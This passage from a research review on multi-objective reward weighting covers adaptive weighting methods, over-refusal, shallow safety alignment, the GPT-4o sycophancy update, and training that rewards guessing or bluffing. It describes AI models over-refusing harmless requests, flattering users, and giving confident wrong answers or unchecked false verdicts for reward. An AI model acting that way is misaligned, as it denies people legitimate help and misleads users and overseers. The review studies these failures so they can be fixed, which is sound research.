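$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{c I_i}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{c I_k}}$$

A larger $c$ makes the weights change faster.

This favours longer gradients, whereas GradNorm is designed to shrink them. With gradients of (10, 0) and (0, 1), the influences are 100 and 1. If $c$ is 0.01, one update changes equal weights to 73% and 27%, with the larger weight going to the objective that already dominates. Lu and colleagues treat a long gradient as a sign that the model still has much to learn on that objective. Wu and colleagues' experiments showed that this can be wrong across different tasks.

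In this case, the method shifted weight to the slower objective. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition maths with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. When they trained each objective separately, conciseness peaked at about step 165 and clarity after step 240. In joint training, the weight on conciseness quickly fell from 0.33 to about 0.2. Most of the weight it lost went to accuracy, whose weight kept growing.

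The table compares this method with fixed weights under GRPO. Each figure is an average over the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front, so it doesn't describe a single finished model.

| Weights | Accuracy | Response length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 50% on accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, 25% on accuracy | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted by gradient | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

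Accuracy received most of the shifted weight but barely changed. Response length improved most clearly, even though conciseness had lost weight. With REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, accuracy rose from 0.760 with equal weights to 0.802.

The training settings may matter as much as the reweighting. In another experiment in the paper, with a constant learning rate and ordinary clipping, GRPO with a fixed 25% weight on accuracy scored 0.837 for accuracy and 0.970 for clarity, with 650 tokens per response, almost the same as the adaptive result. Lu and colleagues also compared the methods at a shared constant learning rate on several datasets and models, and they report that reweighting still gave better trade-offs. The gains were limited on Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, where shorter responses consistently lowered accuracy.

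### When failure and mastery give the same signal

Methods that weight tasks by their losses need another signal under GRPO. The GRPO objective is zero when the responses to a prompt are all wrong or all right, so a task the model always fails can look the same as one it has mastered. *Multi-Task GRPO* therefore bases its weights partly on the actual rewards.

The simple rule of maximizing the reward on the worst task gives no weight to a task that is almost as bad. If three tasks have average rewards of 0.29, 0.30 and 0.60, all the weight goes to the first. In a trial with three kinds of puzzle, the weight quickly concentrated on whichever task was currently worst, and Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, got almost no weight for long periods.

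Multi-Task GRPO corrects this by also measuring improvement. Each task gets the signal

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k$$

where $J_k$ is its average reward and $I_k$ is the latest change in its GRPO objective. Tasks with signals below the weighted average gain weight. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, one task has a reward of 0.3 and has just improved by 0.05, and another has a reward of 0.4 and has stalled. Their signals are 0.11 and 0.08, so the stalled task gains weight despite its higher reward. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on the worst task.

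These weights have little effect if many of a task's prompts produce no gradient. The method therefore also uses a sampler that keeps drawing prompts until each task has its intended share of the usable ones, or until it reaches a limit.

The researchers tested the parts separately on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using Countdown, logic puzzles called Zebra and pattern puzzles called ARC. They included DAPO in the comparison, a GRPO variant that discards prompts that produce no gradient and loosens the clipping rule.

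| Method | Worst-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with changing weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| New sampler with equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |

Changing the weights without the sampler helped the worst task but lowered the average by 8 points. ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 in that run but made up only about 0.45 of the usable prompts. Combining the new weights with the sampler raised worst-task accuracy to 58.8%. Equal weights were therefore enough for most of the improvement over GRPO, once training concentrated on prompts that produced a gradient. Also changing the weights added about 4 points.

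The combined method also did better with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths, ARC and science questions, reaching a worst-task accuracy of 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for DAPO and 15.0% for GRPO. In an experiment with nine tasks, a larger $\lambda$ raised worst-task accuracy but lowered the average, so the developer still has to trade one off against the other.

All of these experiments balanced separate tasks, each with its own prompts and checkable answers. A sampler can give ARC more prompts, but it can't separate accuracy from conciseness when both rewards score the same response.

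### Criteria the model has already met

For open-ended writing, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge scores one by one. If the weights are fixed, fluency and formatting count just as much toward the total score after the model has largely mastered them. Small differences in either can then outweigh failure on a harder requirement.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, reduced the weight of such criteria. Their method first ranks the responses to a prompt with the original weights. It then estimates how well the model meets each criterion, from 0 to 1, by averaging the judge's scores with slightly more emphasis on the better responses. If this estimate is $P_k$, the criterion's new weight is proportional to

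$$w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^{\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Huang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 2, so a criterion with twice as much room for improvement gets about four times the weight. The method rescales the weights to keep their total unchanged.

Suppose the estimates are 0.9 for fluency, 0.9 for format and 0.4 for following a difficult instruction. With equal original weights, the new weights are in the ratio 1:1:36. The table shows how the new weights reverse the ranking of two responses.

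| Response | Fluency | Format | Instruction | Equal weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| B | 8.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 21.5 | 14.1 |

The reward depends on which response wins each comparison, and large wins count double. New weights therefore affect training only when they change which response wins or whether the win counts as large.

Huang and colleagues trained three Qwen models on rubrics for general and scientific questions. The table gives averages over six tests.

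| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Emphasis on the lowest-scoring criterion | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, starting from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Focal Reward, starting from GPT-4o's weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

Focal Reward improved the average by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed weights. More than half of the gain on the largest model came from a single test, Arena-Hard. As intended, scores also rose more on the criteria that the original models had met worst. Emphasizing only the lowest-scoring criterion did worse than equal weights on all three models, much as concentrating on the worst task had caused problems in Multi-Task GRPO.

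In these comparisons, the changing weights beat a few fixed ones. None of the comparisons included a model trained on the hard criteria alone, so they don't show that the easy criteria had crowded out the hard ones.

### Objectives that cannot catch up

An objective may lag because its labels are noisy, the model can't learn it, or the available data are inadequate. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with face images, the classifiers for glasses and head pose ended up always giving the most common answer, and their error rates stayed at 8.1% and 38.9% under every weighting. GradNorm tends to keep raising the weight of such tasks, at the expense of tasks that could still improve. Chen and colleagues suggested detecting stuck tasks and excluding them from the balancing.

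The same problem can arise with rewards. In Multi-Task GRPO, an impossible task would have a low reward and no improvement, so its weight would keep growing. With Focal Reward, a criterion that the judge scores erratically might never average close to full marks, so it would keep a large weight. CoBa partly protects against this by moving weight away from a task that levels off, but it would also move weight away from a hard task on a temporary plateau.

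Lu and colleagues' gradient-based method has the opposite weakness. If no response earns the reward for an objective, that reward has no gradient and no influence, so its weight falls relative to objectives with positive influence. Raising the weight wouldn't help until the model produces some successes.

Reweighting also depends on measuring each objective well. No method can raise the weight of a property that has no loss or reward of its own, and a poor measure can make the balance worse. For example, a rule like Focal Reward's would treat Lu and Jiang's toxicity-based harmlessness reward as mastered from the start and remove nearly all of its weight, even if the model often complied with dangerous requests.

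## Whether harmlessness is starved

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a case at the AI company Anthropic in which harmlessness crowded out helpfulness. Crowdworkers talked to a model and compared pairs of its responses. In ordinary conversations they chose the more helpful response. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which the researchers counted as the worse one. A preference model, which is a reward model trained on these choices, supplied the reward for training the assistant.

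Many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought this made sense because they expected refusal to be easier to learn than helpfulness. A model can probably score very well on provocative prompts by replying "I can't answer that", which only requires it to recognize harmful requests.

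The score curves from a 52-billion-parameter model fit that explanation. During training, its harmlessness score rose into the upper tail of the preference model's scores for responses in the harmlessness comparisons. Its helpfulness score stayed well within the usual range for the helpfulness comparisons, so helpfulness probably had room to improve. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. If harmlessness had been starved, its score should have lagged instead. The curves don't include a model trained on helpfulness alone, so they can't show how much joint training reduced helpfulness.

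Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. More harmlessness data of the same kind would have done little to improve refusals, because the models learned from it only what to avoid. They never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looked like beyond the first turn of a conversation. Bai and colleagues wanted a model more like a "hostage negotiator", which would explain why the request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

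*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from Anthropic, traced the evasiveness to the crowdworkers' instructions. Workers had judged responses on harm alone, and an evasive reply is completely harmless, so evasion tended to win. For the follow-up's tests, the researchers told workers to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless responses. Under these instructions, the harmlessness rating of a model trained on the older data fell late in training, probably because the model was becoming more evasive, although a separate score for absolute harmfulness showed it becoming steadily less harmful. Whether harmlessness was improving therefore depended on whether the graders penalized evasion.

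*Constitutional AI* replaced human judgements of harm with judgements from a language model applying written principles. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, although overtrained versions added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to many replies.

Some harmlessness rewards still favour a flat refusal. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives the scores of two replies to a request for help with a phishing website.

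| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, then offers legitimate guidance | 11.81 | 12.31 |
| Refuses and warns of legal consequences | −5.06 | 18.50 |

The second reply scores higher once harmlessness has more than about 73% of the total weight. Chen and colleagues give an example of the same shift in a trained model. With 80% of the weight on harmlessness, the model flatly refused a request for explicit sexual content. With equal weights, it declined but offered to write a romantic scene instead.

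### Over-refusal in 2025 and 2026

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six recent models from three companies thousands of prompts in August 2026 and found that they rarely refused harmless requests on the best-known over-refusal tests. Jordan then resampled the prompts that each model had refused, leaving out the clearly harmful ones. Each model was inconsistent on between 9 and 144 of the roughly 7,000 prompts, sometimes refusing and sometimes answering.

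The older tests may also miss newer forms of the problem. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generated new borderline questions, and models' rankings on these had little relation to their rankings on XSTest, a widely used older test. On average, models refused 16.3% of the harmless questions about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. This would happen if models differed mainly in how readily they refuse, and less in how well they tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

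A refusal rate can't separate these two abilities. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biology prompts, therefore also uses Youden's J. This is normally the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 50% of harmless ones scores 0.40. One that refuses 70% and 5% scores 0.65, though it refuses less often overall.

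Refusals can be far more common in technical work. On *GlobeBench* (2026), in which models simulate environments in text, four Claude models refused between 41% and 80% of the items, almost always because a request triggered the provider's restrictions on cyber content. Newer versions refused less, and Claude Fable's refusal rate fell from 80% in version 5 to 41% in version 5.1. If a separate filter applied those restrictions, the figures are weak evidence of what the models learned in training. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, provides a clearer example of a model's own behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook its own workspace files for suspicious third-party code and refused to edit them.

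### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI tried to make flat refusal less rewarding. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) begins with two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model answered fully when the request read like an engineering problem, and refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. It had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, so it could be too permissive or too strict depending on the wording.

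Their alternative, safe completion, scores the response itself. One grader rates its safety and another its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the helpfulness score includes credit for useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two scores. The table compares this product with a sum, using invented scores.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
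| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe partial answer | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Adding the two scores gives the flat refusal more than two-thirds of the best response's reward, while multiplying them gives it a sixth. Multiplying works like a conditioned reward in both directions, since a response gets little reward for meeting one objective unless it also meets the other.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on models that otherwise had the same design and training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe completion improved safety when the user's intent was unclear. On malicious prompts, safety stayed similar overall but declined slightly on those about illegal activity, and the safe responses became more helpful by more than 1 point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score.

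Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion responses as safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained response more helpful in 30%. The refusal-trained model could therefore have become more helpful without becoming less safe. The safe-completion model also learned from different example answers, so multiplying the scores may not be the only reason for the difference.

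### Reward models trained on both objectives

The best evidence that harmlessness can lose out to helpfulness comes from reward models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's published comparisons, using only the helpfulness data, only the harmlessness data, or both. The table shows how often each type of model scored the better response higher.

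| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| Do Not Answer | 88.7% | 11.2% | 31.2% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

The mixed model scored an average of about 10 points lower than the harmlessness-only model across all eight harmlessness tests, but only about 1 point lower than the helpfulness-only model across 17 helpfulness tests. The mixed models kept simple preferences, such as refusing offensive requests, but lost most of the preference for refusing dangerous ones. Anthropic's data contain more comparisons for helpfulness than for harmlessness, which may explain some of the difference.

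However, the harmlessness-only model reached its high scores by favouring refusal for almost every request. On XSTest, it preferred refusal for 98.7% of the requests a model should refuse and 94.2% of those it should answer. The difference between these rates (Youden's J, in percentage points) is 4 points for the harmlessness-only model, 3 for the helpfulness-only model and 50 for the mixed model, so only the mixed model had learned to distinguish the two kinds of request.

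This complicates the usual test for crowding out. A jointly trained model will normally score lower on harmlessness than a model that refuses everything, and the lower score may reflect better judgement. The same applies to comparisons with the harmlessness-only model in Li and colleagues' GAPO experiments.

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the conflict inside the reward models. For each objective, they identified the 10% of neurons most active on its data. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% by chance. Setting the shared neurons to zero in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Doing the same to neurons specific to either objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

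They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-objective model into the mixed model. On harmlessness tests, the two sources tended to change accuracy in opposite directions. Their agreement was −0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tests, agreement was close to zero for both shared and randomly chosen neurons. The objectives seem to compete for the same neurons in these models, but the evidence is much stronger on the harmlessness tests.

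The conflict may be weaker in large reward models. When Bai, Jones and colleagues increased the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter preference model but only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

Interference in a reward model also differs from interference in the assistant trained on it. If a reward model ranks a dangerous answer above a refusal, the assistant can learn to maximize the reward and still become less safe. Balancing gradients in the assistant's training would not correct that error. Conversely, two accurate, separate reward models could produce conflicting gradients when used to train one assistant. Tanwar and Atanasova trained no assistants, so their results show that harmlessness can be lost in the reward model, before an assistant is trained on it.

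### Refusing on cue and staying safe

A model can learn to start with a stock refusal whenever a request resembles the harmful ones in its training data. It is harder to learn to judge borderline requests correctly and to stay safe when the wording or subject is unfamiliar. Success with stock refusals may remove the incentive to learn these harder skills, in which case one form of harmlessness would crowd out another.

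Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found signs that harmlessness is starved. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the version without safety training begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

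Qi and colleagues compared the token probabilities that models with and without safety training assign to harmful answers. The probabilities differed mostly over the first few tokens, which the researchers call shallow safety alignment. If a reply does not open with a refusal, the training has much less influence on the rest.

They explain the shortcut partly by the replies that appear in training. People writing example answers don't normally begin to help with a harmful request and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a reply that starts badly, so it gets almost no training in recovering from one. Schaul and colleagues described a similar coupling, where a model gets little training on what it rarely does.

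In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on gradients. Once a refusal has begun, even an untrained model can predict much of the rest. If it gives each later token a probability close to 1, those tokens contribute almost no gradient, so training mainly changes the opening. But in the two Llama models they measured, the later probabilities were closer to 0.5. The factor $1-p$ in the gradient is then still half its maximum, so predictability probably explains only part of the effect.

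In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested more directly whether ordinary training leaves the harder form unlearned. They took three models whose safety training had been removed and retrained them with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. Their method introduced the pairs from easy to hard and periodically updated the reference model, the earlier copy against which DPO measures change.

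The method raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points over standard DPO on pairs like those in training, but it cut the average share of harmful replies on unfamiliar sets of harmful requests from 23.5% to 9.9%. It also suppressed unsafe text more strongly well beyond the opening of a response. Standard training had therefore left the models much less safe on unfamiliar requests than they could have been with the same data, and accuracy on the familiar pairs barely reflected this difference.

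These runs had no separate helpfulness objective, so competition with helpfulness can't explain the shortfall. Training on easy cases before hard ones helped, so learning the easy cases first didn't prevent the models from learning the hard ones. Updating the reference model may have contributed to the improvement by letting the models change more overall, but a version with a fixed reference still achieved 9.7 of the 13.6 points. Over-refusal stayed at or near zero on XSTest, but that test may not detect it on newer borderline questions.

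Shallow safety training can leave a model's knowledge of harm unused. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of harm became clearer as a harmful reply went on. The researchers could read these signs much more easily from an inserted copy of the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn than from the ordinary words of the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) makes the model assess a request before deciding whether to answer, and its training changes the model throughout that assessment instead of mainly in the first few tokens. Both results suggest that shallow safety comes partly from how developers train harmlessness and would remain a problem even without a competing objective.

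### Experiments that cannot show starvation

Many multi-objective experiments can't show whether harmlessness is starved. For example, Lu and Jiang's toxicity-based harmlessness reward started at 0.999 out of 1, so its standard deviation at that point was at most about 0.03, and it had almost no influence on the update.

Other experiments use objectives that barely conflict. *Which Preferences to Train On?* checked how often two reward models preferred the same response in a pair. On dialogue, they systematically disagreed, so improving one objective usually worsened the other. On summaries, agreement was close to the 50% expected by chance. For one pair of summary objectives, even training a separate model for each weighting produced only slightly different results. A method may appear to balance such objectives only because they conflict so little.

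The choice of prompts also affects how much a model learns about harmlessness. Responses to a cooking question, for example, usually get about the same harmlessness reward, so they provide little training signal for it. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) attributes much of the apparent conflict between objectives to prompts that limit which rewards a response can earn. Its method finds prompts that exercise only one objective and rewrites them to involve several. Training on the rewritten prompts improved harmlessness in particular, which suggests that the original prompts provided too little signal for that objective.

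Misleading labels can produce the same symptoms as starvation. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to check whether responses in two popular datasets were safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because the label only marks the safer of two responses. In the single-turn part of Anthropic's data, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, and many had been rejected because they were less helpful. A model trained to imitate the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF could become less harmless even if harmlessness were its only objective.

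## Whether honesty is starved

Honesty can decline during training for three reasons that look alike in an evaluation:

- The reward doesn't measure honesty.
- The reward pays for honesty, but dishonesty pays more.
- Honesty would pay more once the model became good at it, but training steers the model away from it first.

The remedy depends on why the model hasn't learned honesty. If the reward leaves honesty out, the developer has to add a way to measure it. If dishonest answers get more reward than honest ones, the developer has to change the reward so that they don't. If honesty is only slow to learn, changing the order of training may be enough.

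Researchers usually study honesty through narrower behaviours, such as contradicting a mistaken user, admitting ignorance, stating confidence accurately or keeping a promise. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

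OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together may have made the model more sycophantic. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses.

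A new reward can have this effect even if nobody lowers the weight on the old one. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main reward but 0.5 higher on user feedback. The flattering reply then scores 0.2 higher on the sum of the two.

If that is what happened, user feedback crowded out a restraint that the main reward had supplied. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no comparison with a model trained without the new signal.

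OpenAI also didn't test specifically for sycophancy before releasing the update. The update generally did well on the existing tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company has since said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

### Calibration after sycophancy training

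A property that the reward ignores doesn't always get much worse. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding sycophancy damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%.

Sahoo used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers. The reward was 1 point for agreeing, 0.2 for hedging and −1 for contradicting the answer, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. Sahoo then measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

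Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. Calibration error was 0.097 before training and 0.103 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.38). Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers gave an error of 0.099.

The training may have been too short to show an effect. The original model also resisted the pressure, correcting the planted answer in two of the three prompts Sahoo sampled before training. Sahoo measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters, but the reward depended on what it wrote. The model could have learned to sound more certain without changing those probabilities.

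### Grading that never credits "I don't know"

Leaving honesty out of the objectives does more predictable harm when only correct answers earn points. If a model is asked for a birthday it hasn't learned, a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none, so guessing scores better on average.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a false claim. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), makes the same case against using accuracy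 as the main measure of a model. Their argument is mainly about evaluations, but a training reward with the same scoring creates the same incentive to guess.

They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns an average of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence $p$ is greater than the target $t$. A mistake loses 1 point when the target is 50% and 9 points when it is 90%. "I don't know" always earns zero, so the model should abstain whenever its confidence is below the target.

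### Paying for abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of scoring as training rewards. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. One reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other differed only in giving 0 for abstaining. They ran the comparison with and without retrieved documents for the model to consult.

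| Documents | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| No | Abstaining earns −1 | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| No | Abstaining earns 0 | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Yes | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Yes | Abstaining earns −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Yes | Abstaining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

When the model had no documents, right-or-wrong scoring eliminated abstention. Correct answers rose by 2.7 points and wrong ones by 12.7, so most of the lost abstentions became mistakes. Abstaining wasn't hard for the model to learn, since it became common once scoring no longer penalized it.

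The model trained to abstain gave fewer correct answers than the one trained to guess, because some guesses are right. With documents, it answered 56.6% of the CRAG questions correctly, compared with 60.3% for the model trained to guess. Averaged over four sets of questions, the gap was larger (44.4% against 52.2%), but wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is $a$, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds $(1+a)/2$. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore set thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. With documents, the model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions respectively, and answered 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8% wrongly.

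The neutral reward for abstaining was judged best because it gave the highest score when wrong answers were subtracted from correct ones. But that score counts an abstention as zero, which favours the model trained with the same rule. If each abstention counted as half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score highest, by about 2 points. The best reward therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

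### Paying for accurate confidence

A model can also answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2$$

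For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when the reported confidence $q$ equals $p$, where it is $p^2$. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the reward averages 0.36 when the model reports 60% confidence, but only 0.20 when it reports 100%.

The form of the penalty matters because a model could make its confidence perfectly accurate by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting zero confidence. Under RLCR, that would score 0, which is never better on average than giving its best answer with honest confidence. Under a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score confidence, the deliberately wrong answer can score higher. If the model's best answer had a 30% chance of being right, giving it and reporting 30% confidence would score about −0.31 on average, compared with 0 for the deliberately wrong answer.

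Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from more than one passage. They removed some of the relevant passages so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The table also gives averages over six unfamiliar tests.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
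| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correctness worsened calibration on the unfamiliar tests but improved it on HotpotQA, probably because accuracy rose to match confidence that had been too high. Adding the calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. Results were similar for models trained on maths, where adding the reward gave a calibration error of 0.10 instead of 0.26 and accuracy of 72.7% instead of 72.9%. Correctness and calibration therefore barely competed on the tasks used for training.

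The RLCR models also reasoned about their uncertainty before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-trained model to do the same, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that reasoning, so most of the improvement came from the reward. But the RLCR model's error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

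### An unchecked claim against a proof

Those rewards rely on an answer key, but sometimes a checker can confirm only one of two verdicts. A test can show that a program has a bug, but passing every test doesn't prove that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies the incentive this creates.

The model judges whether a program is correct. Answering "correct" earns a reward of $b$ with no check. Answering "buggy" earns $r$ only if the model also gives an input on which the program fails, and otherwise earns nothing. So on a buggy program, the false answer is always rewarded, while the honest one is rewarded only if the model finds such an input.

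Let $p$ be the share of its counterexamples that work. The honest verdict earns $pr$ on average and the bluff earns $b$. When a GRPO group contains both, the update therefore favours honesty on average if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Most of the experiments used logic puzzles instead of programs. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. A claim that the goal follows goes unchecked. To report honestly that a goal doesn't follow, the model must give a valid list of everything that does.

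In the harder version of the puzzles, possible goals have proofs three levels deep. The starting model's lists were valid 66% of the time. With $r$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.717, the ratio was 0.66/0.717, or 0.92, so bluffing earned more reward. Preparatory training raised that rate to 77%, and the same values of $r$ and $b$ then gave 0.77/0.717, or 1.07, so honesty earned more.

### Why honesty can dip before it rises

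That comparison leaves out the correct programs, for which "correct" is the right answer. Training on them makes the model more inclined to say "correct" in general, including about buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov call the strength of this pull $\kappa$. With it included, a training step raises honesty when

$$\tilde p \cdot \frac{r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate weighted towards the buggy programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The pull is the product of three factors:

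$$\kappa = s \cdot \frac{W_o}{W_t} \cdot \frac{c}{b}$$

The totals $W_t$ and $W_o$ measure how uncertain the model's verdicts are on buggy and correct programs, respectively. A program that the model labels buggy with probability $h$ adds $h(1-h)$ to its total, which is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 when the model gives one verdict 99% of the time. The amount $c$ is how much more reward the right verdict gets than the wrong one on a correct program. The factor $s$ measures how strongly training on one kind of program shifts verdicts on the other, relative to its effect among buggy programs.

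In the code experiments, $c$ equals $b$. If the model is equally undecided about both kinds of program and $s$ is 1, then $\kappa$ is 1 and the average reward for the honest verdict has to be twice that for the bluff. Once the model has mostly settled on the correct programs, so that $W_o$ is a tenth of $W_t$, the average reward for the honest verdict has to be only 10% higher than that for the bluff.

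Honesty can therefore fall early in training and recover later under the same reward. On puzzles with proofs two levels deep, the model started runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 by giving the honest verdict on 99% of impossible goals. This share fell to between 84% and 94%, then rose to between 94% and 98%. Honesty kept falling for some steps after the balance shifted in its favour, partly because Adam's running average still contained the earlier gradients.

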